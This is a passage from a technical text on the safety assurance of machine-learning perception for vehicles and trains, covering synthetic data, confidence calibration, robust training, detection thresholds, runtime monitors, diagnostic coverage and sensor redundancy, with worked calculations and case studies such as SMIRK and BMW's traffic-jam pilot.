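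The synthetic rain needs the most evidence. There were too few images of heavy rain, so Hawkins adds artificial ones, using generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog. People check a random sample of the generated images, but they can only tell whether an image looks like rain, not whether it affects the detector as real rain does. To compare the detector's recall on real and synthetic rain, the developer would need a few hundred real images of signs in heavy rain, kept out of training. If the same software also produces the test images, a detector can pass the test by learning to handle the software's artefacts.

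The collection is too small to cover every combination of conditions. The six conditions have four, four, four, three, three and three levels, giving 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations are impossible, but a collection with equal numbers of images per class would have only about 1,200 of stop signs, and a fifth of those are set aside for internal testing. Hawkins counts how many images show each level of rain or fog, but these counts cannot establish that the combinations are present. A developer would do better to require every pair of levels from different conditions and add the three-way combinations that experts consider dangerous.

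### The haze test

In Hawkins's case, people outside the development team build the verification set. They add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins then uses DeepCert, a tool for testing and formally verifying robustness, to find how much haze the model tolerates. The selected model keeps its mAP at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

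This level is a setting in the image software, but the vehicle needs a limit it can apply on the road. If 0.5 means that fog replaces half the light from the sign, the setting can be roughly converted to visibility. In uniform fog, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is roughly the distance at which 5 percent is left. If half is left at 80 metres, the greatest distance in the stop-sign requirement, visibility is 80 × ln 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 350 metres. If half is left at 20 metres, it is about 90 metres. On this reading, the test supports detection at 80 metres only in fairly light fog.

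Hawkins wants to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The case doesn't include a test of drivers on the same images, so a result of 0.90 can't establish this.

### Choosing a model that fits the task

A model that is too complex for its task can overfit, meaning that it memorises accidental details of the training images. A model that is too simple underfits, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that matter. An error rate of 1 percent on the training images and 6 percent on new ones suggests overfitting, while 6 percent on both suggests underfitting. Burton notes that one model can overfit in some parts of the ODD and underfit in others, so the developer should compare the two error rates separately for each condition.

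Hawkins starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar and the network then needs less training. The new network may retain the truck model's weaknesses, so the developer should ask for the list of that model's known errors and test the new network for them.

A simple model can make the safety argument much easier. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that uses microphones in a car's wheel housings to judge whether the road is dry, so that the chassis control can adapt. The only dangerous error is reporting a dry road when it isn't, because a "not dry" result makes the car's control more cautious. An earlier version had no special safety requirement because the car limited how much it relied on the result. Loosening those limits raised the requirement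 to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262.

The model learns typical sound patterns, or prototypes, for dry roads and for other roads. It then measures the distance between the current sound and the dry prototype, and reports a dry road only if this distance is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the sound of a wet road lies at a distance of 3. If the prototype stays fixed, a disturbance must shift the measured features by more than 1 before the component reports a dry road, a simple guarantee that a deep neural network does not provide.

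The team could also inspect the prototypes and check that they matched what engineers know about the sound of dry and wet roads. There were far too many combinations of tyres, surfaces and other influences to test them all. Experts shortened the list, for example by keeping only the smallest and largest tyre sizes, and the model's gradual response to changes justified fewer road tests. The component combines readings from several microphones at several moments before it reports a dry road, and if the readings conflict, it reports "not dry".

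The simple model generalises poorly to new kinds of road surface. It also adjusts the dry prototype to the driving situation, which sometimes moves the prototype towards the sounds of roads that aren't dry and makes the dangerous error more likely. Burton and colleagues proposed checks during use for such cases and recommended an independent review. Their argument is much stronger on why the model works than on how often it fails, because they left open what failure rate the component should achieve and how much testing is enough.

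This approach doesn't transfer directly to pedestrian detection. No single prototype can describe all pedestrians, and a car that treated every unclear image as a pedestrian would hardly move. The case is more useful as an example of separating out smaller tasks that a simple model can do.

### Correcting the confidence scores

In temperature scaling, a constant T divides the model's raw output z for each label before the usual softmax formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

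score of label k = e^(zₖ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ T) over all labels j)

Suppose the model produces 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "post".

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Score with T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

If the model is right in only 63 percent of such cases, T = 2 corrects its overconfidence. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains, the developer chooses the T that minimises the sum of −ln(score of the correct label) over labelled examples, which should be separate from the training data. Confident mistakes add a lot to this sum. A score of 0.01 for the correct label adds 4.6, while a score of 0.5 adds 0.7.

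To check the result, the developer groups new detections by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. Burton's remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate also reflect how the system uses the scores. If a model accepts 700 of 1,000 inputs at its cut-off and gets 680 of them right, the remaining accuracy rate is 68 percent and the remaining error rate is 2 percent.

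*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. But a single temperature fitted in clear weather may be wrong in fog. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report that such corrections help 3D object detectors on familiar data but don't adapt when conditions change. Their own method, which also accounts for how unusual the detector's internal features for an object are, did better in both situations. None of these methods helps when the detector never proposes a box for a pedestrian, because there is no score to correct.

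### Robust training and what it costs

In adversarial training, a program takes each training image x with correct label y and searches for the small disturbance δ that harms the model most. The model then trains on the disturbed image:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here, θ stands for the model's parameters, ε limits the size of the disturbance, and the loss measures how wrong the output is. Each search step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. *Generalist++* (2025) reduced the search from ten steps to three to make training on the large image collection ImageNet practical.

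Making a model robust to tiny disturbances usually lowers its accuracy on undisturbed images. According to one explanation, summarised in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), some details in an image help the model classify it but change under such disturbances, so a robust model cannot rely on them.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust image classifiers with that of ordinarily trained models. For 90 of them, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of disturbance, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Bunzel didn't retrain the models in pairs, so differences in training methods may explain part of the gap. The figures also cover only classifiers, and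 the loss for a pedestrian detector could be larger or smaller.

Training a model with stronger disturbances can reduce its ordinary accuracy while barely improving its robustness. In a comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), ordinary accuracy fell from 82.1 to 77.6 percent, while accuracy under attack rose only from 50.7 to 50.9 percent.

Newer methods of adversarial training reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, at least for some tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested models that recognise a location from a photograph. When accuracy on ordinary images could fall by no more than 5 points, plain adversarial training produced no usable model. The new method stayed within that limit and found the right place under attack in 47 percent of cases with one model and 55 percent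 with another. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56 and 58 percent, but by the time it overtook the new method, it had lost about three times as much accuracy on ordinary images.

Whether robust training improves safety depends on how common the disturbances are and how much the training raises the miss rate in other encounters. Suppose disturbances affect 1 percent of encounters, and training lowers the miss rate there from 30 to 10 percent. This prevents 2,000 misses per million encounters. If the miss rate in the other 99 percent rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, that adds 3,960 misses, and the robust model is worse overall. If it rises only to 0.2 percent, that adds 990, and the robust model is better. The developer should also train with disturbances that occur in practice, such as sensor noise, because resistance to a deliberate attack may not help in fog.

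### Moving the detection threshold

Lowering a detector's confidence cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and it requires no retraining. The following results are invented and assume 10,000 images containing 1,000 pedestrians.

| Cut-off | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | |
| 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 2 |
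| 0.3 | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4,000 | 350 |

Avoiding each additional miss adds more false alarms than avoiding the previous one. A developer willing to accept up to 50 false alarms to avoid one miss would choose 0.3 from these four settings.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, turn this choice into a rule. Let λ be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, and p the probability that a proposed box contains a real object. Dropping the box has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The detector should therefore keep the box if

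p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 50, which treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector keeps every box whose estimated probability p of being real is at least 2 percent. This rule works only if p is well calibrated. If boxes with a p of 2 percent are real only 0.2 percent of the time, the detector accepts about 500 false alarms among them for each miss avoided, instead of about 50.

Their tests with a current detector show how much the best cut-off depends on conditions. With a cut-off set on clear days to keep the share of missed objects within 20 percent, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate cut-offs for night images brought the share back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, 117 per image would be more than four million an hour, and hardly any later check could filter out enough of them. In this case, the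 developer should improve the detector or keep the car off the road at night.

The method behind these cut-offs, conformal risk control, adds a small safety margin. It chooses the highest cut-off for which

(n × average share missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.2

where n is the number of images used to set it. With 100 images, the average share missed can be at most 19.2 percent. The guarantee covers the average over new images from the same conditions, and it leaves open which objects the detector misses. Separate cut-offs also require the car to know the current conditions, and Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

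### Narrowing the ODD

When the other measures are not enough, the developer can exclude the conditions in which the model fails. In the earlier day-and-night example, 4.51 of the 4.6 serious injuries per 10 million hours came from encounters at night, so restricting the vehicle to daytime should prevent 98 percent of them. This measure can reduce risk more than any amount of retraining, but it makes the vehicle less useful.

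The reduction depends on enforcing the restriction. If the car fails to recognise one night encounter in ten as night, 0.45 night-time injuries remain. Adding the 0.09 from daytime gives 0.54, six times what the developer expected. An exclusion also has to match the confirmed cause, as the example of dark clothing mistaken for darkness showed. Before relying on the exclusion, the developer should check that the remaining errors no longer cluster near the new boundary, for instance at dusk or in tunnels.

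### Checking that the measure worked

Retraining can make a model worse at something else, so *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls for evidence that a change doesn't degrade other properties unacceptably. The simplest check is to run the old and new models on the same fresh test images and count, for each group, the errors that disappeared and those that appeared.

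| Group | People in test | Missed by old model | Missed by new model | No longer missed | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bicycle | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 250 | 10 |
| Walking | 50,000 | 50 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| In a wheelchair | 500 | 10 | 25 | 2 | 17 |

Misses fall from 360 to 140, but the new model misses more than twice as many wheelchair users. If the models were equally good for this group, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The 20 to 15 split for people walking could easily be due to chance. The developer should make the same comparison for false positives and incorrect labels.

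When a developer tests a new model on many groups, a few will look worse by chance, so the developer should retest those groups on new images before acting on the results. In a small group, a real problem may not show up. If the new model misses none of 100 wheelchair users, its miss rate for them could still be as high as 3 percent.

These comparisons can reveal changes only in groups that someone has defined. To look for new kinds of error, the developer can run both models on unlabelled recordings and examine the images on which they disagree. Only those images need labels, but this method won't find people whom both models miss. The developer also has to redo the search for failures in simulation and the grouping of errors, since the new model may have different weak points.

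The comparison must use the software that will run in the vehicle. Developers often shrink a network or reduce its numerical precision to fit the car's computer, and either step can change its errors. Retraining also changes the confidence scores, so the developer has to refit T and the cut-off before comparing the models.

### Why a reused test set flatters the model

Hawkins trains many candidate models and uses the internal test data to find those that meet the requirements, but some will pass by luck. Suppose the requirement were a recall of 90 percent, and 100 candidates all had a true recall of 88 percent. A fifth of the 52,000 images, divided equally among 43 classes, gives about 240 images of stop signs. On a test of that size, each candidate has about a 20 percent chance of finding at least 90 percent of the signs. If their results were independent, about 20 candidates would pass,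 and the best would score about 93 percent. Real candidates tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

The separately made verification set corrects this, because the selected model's luck on the internal test doesn't carry over. But the set works properly only once, because if the model fails and the team retrains it without improving it, the new version has another chance of passing by luck. If each version has a 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one of five passes is 67 percent.

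A developer can limit the problem by recording every attempt and keeping the final test data with a separate group that reports only whether the model passed. The developer can also plan for several attempts by making each test stricter. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5 percent across up to ten attempts, each attempt can have only a 0.5 percent chance. The model must then complete about 5.3 ÷ p encounters without a failure instead of 3 ÷ p, where p is the permitted failure rate. If p is five misses in a million, that is about 1.06 million encounters instead of 600,000. The calculation holds only if the team learns nothing from a failed test except that the model failed. Once the developers have seen the test images, they should move them to the challenge set and collect new ones for the final test.

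## Containing errors in use: operation-time measures

If a detector still misses too many people after retraining, the developer can add a runtime monitor to catch its errors while the system runs. A runtime monitor is a program that observes an ML model's inputs, internal signals or outputs and raises an alert when an output looks unsafe to use. The alert only helps if the system can respond safely, for example by relying on another sensor, slowing down or stopping.

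Burton divides operation-time measures into four kinds. They use different information and therefore catch different errors.

| Measure | Information it uses | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs | The input, the model's scores and its internal signals | Doubtful labels, errors on strange images | Confident errors on ordinary images |
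| Plausibility checks | The outputs, usually over several images | False positives, changing labels, objects that vanish | People the model never detected |
| A second channel | Another sensor or algorithm | Misses and false alarms that only one channel produces | Errors that both channels make |
| Limits outside the component | Speed, weather, location | Late detections | A miss that lasts until the collision |

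### Uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitor rejects every output whose confidence score is below a cut-off, so its reliability depends on how well the scores are calibrated. Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the detector on the training images and raises an alert when a new image produces a value outside a neuron's range.

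The developer has to choose how unusual an input must be for the monitor to reject it. At ten images a second, a cut-off that rejects 1 percent of ordinary images produces 360 false alarms an hour.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates monitors by what they check for. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the operating conditions are the intended ones. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor checks for inputs on which the particular model will fail, whether or not they are familiar.

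A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can miss most of a detector's errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector errs on 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 95 on familiar ones. Even a monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image would catch only 50 of the 145 errors, or 34 percent, and it would also reject 450 correct outputs.

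### Plausibility checks and the missing pedestrian

A plausibility check compares the model's outputs with physical limits or with earlier outputs. If a supposed pedestrian moves four metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, a speed of 144 km/h, the detector has almost certainly made a mistake. Dario and colleagues review monitors including one that checks for objects of abnormal size or position, labels that change from one image to the next, and objects that suddenly disappear.

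Checking each image against earlier detections can catch some false negatives. If the detector has followed a person for ten images and finds nobody in the eleventh, the system can briefly assume that the person is still there. But if the detector never found the person, there is no track to continue and no low-scoring box to reject. An alert about an unfamiliar image may still warn that something could be missing, but an ordinary-looking street with an undetected pedestrian triggers no alert.

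False negatives are therefore the hardest errors to catch in use, and the car drives on after one. Some researchers have trained a second model to find traffic signs that the first one missed, but the second model also misses some. Radar can detect an object in the road without identifying it, so the car must then decide whether to brake for every unidentified reflection, including those from drain covers.

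### Limits outside the component

A slower car is more likely to stop in time after a late detection. With a braking deceleration of 7 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, the faster car hits the person at about 32 km/h, while the slower one stops in time. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, the slower car still hits the person, though at a lower speed.

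Limits that apply only in certain conditions need a trigger. For example, a rule to slow down in rain depends on a sensor that recognises rain, and the developer has to test that sensor like any other monitor. A permanent speed limit needs no trigger, but it also slows the vehicle on clear days.

### Diagnostic coverage for each class of error

The developer calculates the diagnostic coverage of an operation-time measure separately for each class of errors, k:

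diagnostic coverage of class k = (errors of class k caught) ÷ (all errors of class k)

Burton sets a required coverage for each class. The following example shows why. It returns to the detector that misses 50 pedestrians in a million, with a limit of five failures in a million, and uses an invented split into classes.

| Class of missed pedestrian | Misses per million | Diagnostic coverage | Failures per million |
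|---|---|---|---|
| In dark clothing | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| Pushing a bicycle | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Crouching | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| All | 50 | 80% | 10 |

The component fails twice as often as the limit allows, and most of the failures involve people crouching. To meet the limit if nothing else changes, coverage of crouching people has to rise to at least 80 percent, which would leave two failures in that class and five in total. Raising coverage for dark clothing to 100 percent would remove only one failure.

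A check's coverage is measured on the detector's errors, and a good detector makes few of them. If a check catches all of 30 errors, its true coverage could still be as low as about 90 percent, by the rule of three for tests without failures. To claim 99 percent coverage, the developer needs about 300 errors, all caught by the check. If the detector misses 50 pedestrians per million, collecting 300 errors requires observing six million pedestrians. Developers can collect errors faster by using a challenge set or inserting artificial errors into the detector's output. The accuracy of the measured coverage then depends on whether those errors resemble the ones that occur in use, for instance in how long they last and whether they coincide with bad weather.

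### What a monitor costs

A monitor that rejected every output would have perfect coverage and make the machine useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that include this cost. They score the expected safety after each output and, separately, the system's expected progress with its task, and average the scores over a labelled test set:

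- Safety gain = safety score with the monitor − safety score without it.
- Residual hazard = safety score with a perfect model − safety score with the monitor.
- Availability cost = task score without the monitor − task score with it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 images, and the monitor raises an alert for 80 of them and for 300 correct outputs. If each uncaught error and each unnecessary alert counts as one point, the safety gain per image is 0.008, the residual hazard 0.002 and the availability cost 0.03. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.01. When all errors have equal weight, as here, the safety gain divided by this sum is the diagnostic coverage, 80 percent.

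Weighting all errors equally is rarely right for a vehicle. If the 80 errors the monitor caught involved people on the pavement and the 20 it missed involved people in the road, coverage would still be 80 percent, but the monitor would have prevented almost no harm. Guerin and colleagues found in experiments that the choice of scoring changed how good a monitor appeared. They also point out that a monitor's test result applies only to the tested model and its ODD, so a monitor that did well with one detector needs to be retested with another.

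Other work has since adopted these measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied them to a monitor that learns fuzzy rules, which have gradual rather than sharp limits, and counted unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to obtain the scores for a whole vehicle by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

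Dario and colleagues tested their three kinds of monitor on a system that finds the runway in camera images during aircraft landings, and they propose comparing monitors by common safety measures. They regard the three kinds as complementary. An ODD monitor can confirm that the weather and the aircraft's position are as intended, but it may miss errors the model makes within those conditions. The other two kinds look for unusual data or unusual model behaviour, but their designers often don't consider the safety of the whole system.

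False alarms can also injure people. If a monitor wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 at ten images a second, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If each made a car brake hard at 50 km/h, the car would brake by mistake every 1.4 km. The example limit from ISO 21448, described earlier, was one mistaken braking in two million kilometres. If each alarm only slowed the car for ten seconds, the car would still spend a tenth of its time driving slowly for no reason.

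Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but takes time. If the monitor must detect the same problem in three consecutive images before it reacts, it reacts 0.2 seconds later, and a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres. A correct alert does not prevent a collision if it comes too late for the car to stop, so the safety score has to include this delay, which tests on separate images cannot measure.

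### SMIRK: a monitor inside a complete safety case

Complete published safety cases for ML components with monitors are rare. One covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) makes both the software and the safety case available for others to use.

SMIRK's detector uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of network that finds and labels objects in a single pass. This makes it fast enough for emergency braking. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells, and each cell predicts boxes that may contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and the kind of object. The program then removes boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. SMIRK also relies on an out-of-distribution check to detect images unlike its training images.

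The team followed the six stages of AMLAS, the University of York's guidance, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence. They tested the ML model and then the whole brake in simulated traffic, since many dangerous situations arise only from interactions between the detector, the braking and the car's movement. They conclude that the evidence is sufficient for the ML component within its ODD. Although they kept the ODD minimal, the safety case became large.

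The conclusion doesn't extend to a real road. Borg and colleagues warn that training on simulated images especially weakens the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. Real streets have statues, posters and coats hanging in shop windows, which a simulator lacks unless somebody adds them. A low rate of false braking in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on a real street. The out-of-distribution check might also treat every photograph from a real camera as unfamiliar.

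If an emergency braking system ignores unfamiliar images, it leaves the driver to deal with the situation and may fail to brake for a real pedestrian, but if it brakes for all of them, it endangers the car behind. Developers face the same trade-off when they select a model, because the formula they use to rank the candidates weighs misses against false alarms. Borg and colleagues advise the whole team to agree on that formula.

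### The arithmetic of redundancy

A second channel could greatly reduce the number of missed pedestrians. If two channels each miss 1 percent of pedestrians, and the misses are independent, both channels miss only 0.01 percent (1 percent of 1 percent). The benefit depends on how the vehicle combines the channels. In the following table, each channel also falsely reports a pedestrian in 0.1 percent of empty scenes, and all errors are independent.

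| The vehicle brakes if | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One single channel detects someone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two channels does | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two channels do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three channels do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The two-out-of-three rule is appealing because it reduces both missed and unnecessary braking. The names of such rules can be ambiguous, since some engineers count the channels needed to brake and others count the channels needed to continue. An assessor should check what happens when the channels disagree.

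These figures change if the channels share a cause of error. Suppose one cause, such as spray from a lorry, makes both channels miss the same pedestrians and accounts for half of each channel's misses. At least 0.5 percent of pedestrians then go undetected by both channels, 50 times the figure for independent channels, and adding the second channel at most halves the 1 percent miss rate of a single channel.

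Engineers often describe this with a beta factor, the share β of each channel's misses that comes from the shared cause. If p is the miss rate of one channel, then approximately

probability that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1 percent, the results are:

| Shared part of the misses, β | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

A shared part of 1 percent doubles the rate. The result depends more on β as the separate channels improve, because the independent part shrinks with the square of p, while the shared part shrinks only in proportion to p.

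### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how much redundancy a driverless freight train would need. They set a limit of one undetected obstacle in ten million hours. Each detection module has two camera channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does.

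They assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day, one module would fail about 0.00013 times an hour. (The paper prints 0.00006 for this product.) That is more than 1,000 times the limit, so they add two more modules and make the train brake unless all three agree that the track is clear. The failure rate becomes

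(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ = 0.00000000034 per hour

This is one undetected obstacle in about three billion hours, almost 300 times better than the limit. The calculation raises 4 percent to the sixth power, which is valid only if errors are independent across all six channels.

The limit allows very few misses from a shared cause. At two obstacles a day, the whole system may miss no more than about 1.2 obstacles in a million. It would reach that limit if a single cause made all six channels miss the same obstacles and accounted for three in 100,000 of each channel's misses. All six channels rely on cameras, so a dark object against dark ballast at dusk would be difficult for each of them to detect, whatever the software.

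Gleirscher and colleagues consider fog, snow and sandstorms, and expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and stop the train. For other shared causes of failure, they propose a statistical test. A program finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If they are, the researchers infer that the channels' misses are independent too. They report no results from the test, and the inference is doubtful. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a good pair. Two channels that rely on different parts of the image can also both miss the same dark object.

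A direct test would count joint misses. By the rule of three, the developer would need 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss to support a limit of 1.2 joint misses per million obstacles. A train that met two obstacles a day would take more than 3,000 years to meet that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged or simulated obstacles. Redundancy reduces the testing needed for each channel, but the developer still needs evidence about the causes of failure that the channels share.

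The analysis also omits false alarms, because its model of the surroundings produces only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track. A system that stops when any of six channels reports something would often stop unnecessarily. If each channel raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, revised and extended the work but kept the design with independent channels. They consider such freight trains certifiable, but say trustworthy assurance of driverless high-speed passenger trains is currently infeasible because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only at speeds up to 120 km/h.

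### BMW's two-out-of-three design

BMW applied redundancy in a car on sale. Its Personal Pilot L3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety framework behind its development and approval in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They warn that they chose their example numbers for clarity, sometimes at the expense of realism.

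In one example, a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as

(misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

which gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The added terms keep the estimate above zero for the sensor that missed nobody. For independent sensors with miss rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that at least two miss is

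p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

or about 11 in a million. To obtain the same estimate by testing the complete system, the developer would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure instead of 1,000. This is where the hundredfold saving in data comes from.

The saving can be larger for stricter targets. In another example, Werling and colleagues allow 0.5 failures per million encounters with a car that has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the way. Testing the whole system would require two million encounters without a failure. By the same formula, about 2,450 encounters would be enough if no sensor missed anything and the sensors were independent.

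The 1,000 encounters provide almost no evidence for that independence. Even if none of them had produced a joint miss, the rate of joint misses could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, about 270 times the calculated 11 in a million. The calculated rate is also sensitive to small departures from independence. If 1 percent of the second sensor's misses also affected the third, the rate would rise by 20 in a million, nearly tripling. If half of them did, the system would miss about one pedestrian in 1,000, and almost all of the saving would be lost. The developer has replaced a large test of the system with a small test of each sensor and an assumption that only other evidence can support.

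Werling and colleagues first assume that sensor errors are independent, but they recognize that sensors can share weaknesses. For example, radar and lidar both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. Their framework measures each sensor's performance separately for every dangerous scenario, so results for stationary cars are not averaged with those for moving ones. They then look for factors that affect several sensors and connect them in a Bayesian network.

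They also show that the design of the experiments matters. In an artificial example, the angle of the stopped car shortened the detection distance only at high speed. A team that changed one factor at a time, starting from low speed, found no effect of the angle in 100 trials. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors six times each, for a total of 96 trials, revealed the effect. Testing combinations can also help find shared causes that arise only when two conditions occur together.

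The framework is much better supported for late detections than for complete misses. Every trial yields detection distances, so the developer can measure how they vary together. Complete misses are rare, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence is hard to estimate from so few. For complete misses, the framework relies mainly on using different types of sensor and training each channel with separate data. Both are good reasons to expect fewer shared misses, but neither provides a value for β. An assessor should ask how large β could be before the car exceeded its limit, and whether any test could have detected a β of that size.

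The example of the partly blocked lane also misprints the three miss rates as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, which are ten times too low. With those values, the combined system would miss about 0.11 in a million and meet the limit of 0.5, but with the correct values it misses 11 in a million, 22 times the limit, even if the sensors are independent.

A simulation of that scenario that also accounts for late detections and collision speed gives about 1.1 severe injuries per million hours. That is more than seven times the rate the example assumes for human drivers in all scenarios together. In a sensitivity analysis, most of the risk comes from the car's own speed. Much of the detection delay comes from filtering out brief sensor readings, but removing the filter would cause too much false braking. Lowering the car's general speed limit would make the function unavailable too often. Werling and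 colleagues instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because cars stop between lanes when that lane is congested. This limit works outside the perception component and does not require detecting its errors.

### When to catch an error and when to remove its cause

The choice between an operation-time and a design-time measure depends first on whether anything in the vehicle can detect the error. A dirty lens or thick fog is easy to detect, and training cannot help the detector find a person who is not visible in the image, so an operation-time check is the natural choice. If the detector confidently misses crouching people on a clear day, and no other sensor finds them, the developer has to improve the detector or keep the vehicle out of places where people crouch in the road.

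The system also needs a safe state that it can reach in time. A slow machine in a fenced area can usually stop, but an aircraft a few seconds from touchdown cannot, and a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. BMW's traffic-jam function stops the car in its lane if the driver does not take over, which is more defensible in a jam at up to 60 km/h than in free-flowing traffic at 130 km/h. If the system reacts by asking the driver to take over, it has to remain safe until the driver responds.

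Harm from stopping should count toward the same risk limit as harm from missed detections. Suppose one stop in 100,000 on a particular road leads to a serious injury, and the acceptance criterion is one serious injury in ten million hours. A monitor that stops the car once in 1,000 hours uses a tenth of that limit. A monitor that stops it every ten hours causes ten times the permitted injuries, even if it catches every error. The developer can therefore let the monitor stop the car for rare conditions, but has to train the detector to handle common ones.

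Where stopping is safe, an unnecessary stop mostly wastes working time. Three two-minute stops a day add up to 25 hours over 250 working days. The developer can compare this recurring loss with the one-time cost of collecting more images. Operators who find the stops annoying may also switch the monitor off.

Most systems need both kinds of measure, and the developer has to test them together. Suppose a model misses 50 pedestrians in a million and a check catches 45 of those misses, a coverage of 90 percent. Retraining then removes 40 of the misses. If the check still caught 90 percent of the remaining ten, the component would fail on one pedestrian in a million. But if the check had already been catching all 40, it catches only five of the remaining ten. Its coverage has fallen to 50 percent, and the component still fails on five pedestrians in a million, as it did before the retraining.

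## Combining the evidence: a robot that must stop for people

The developer now knows how often the model makes each class of error and how many of those errors the checks catch. Before release, the developer must show that these results together meet the acceptance criterion. Burton states this requirement as a single condition, and the example of a person detector for a robot arm shows how hard it is to meet.

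### Burton's combined condition

For each safety-related property k of the model, numbered from 1 to n, the developer needs two results:

Eₖ(Sₖ, Mₘ) ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ(Sₖ, Mₘ) ≥ DCₖ

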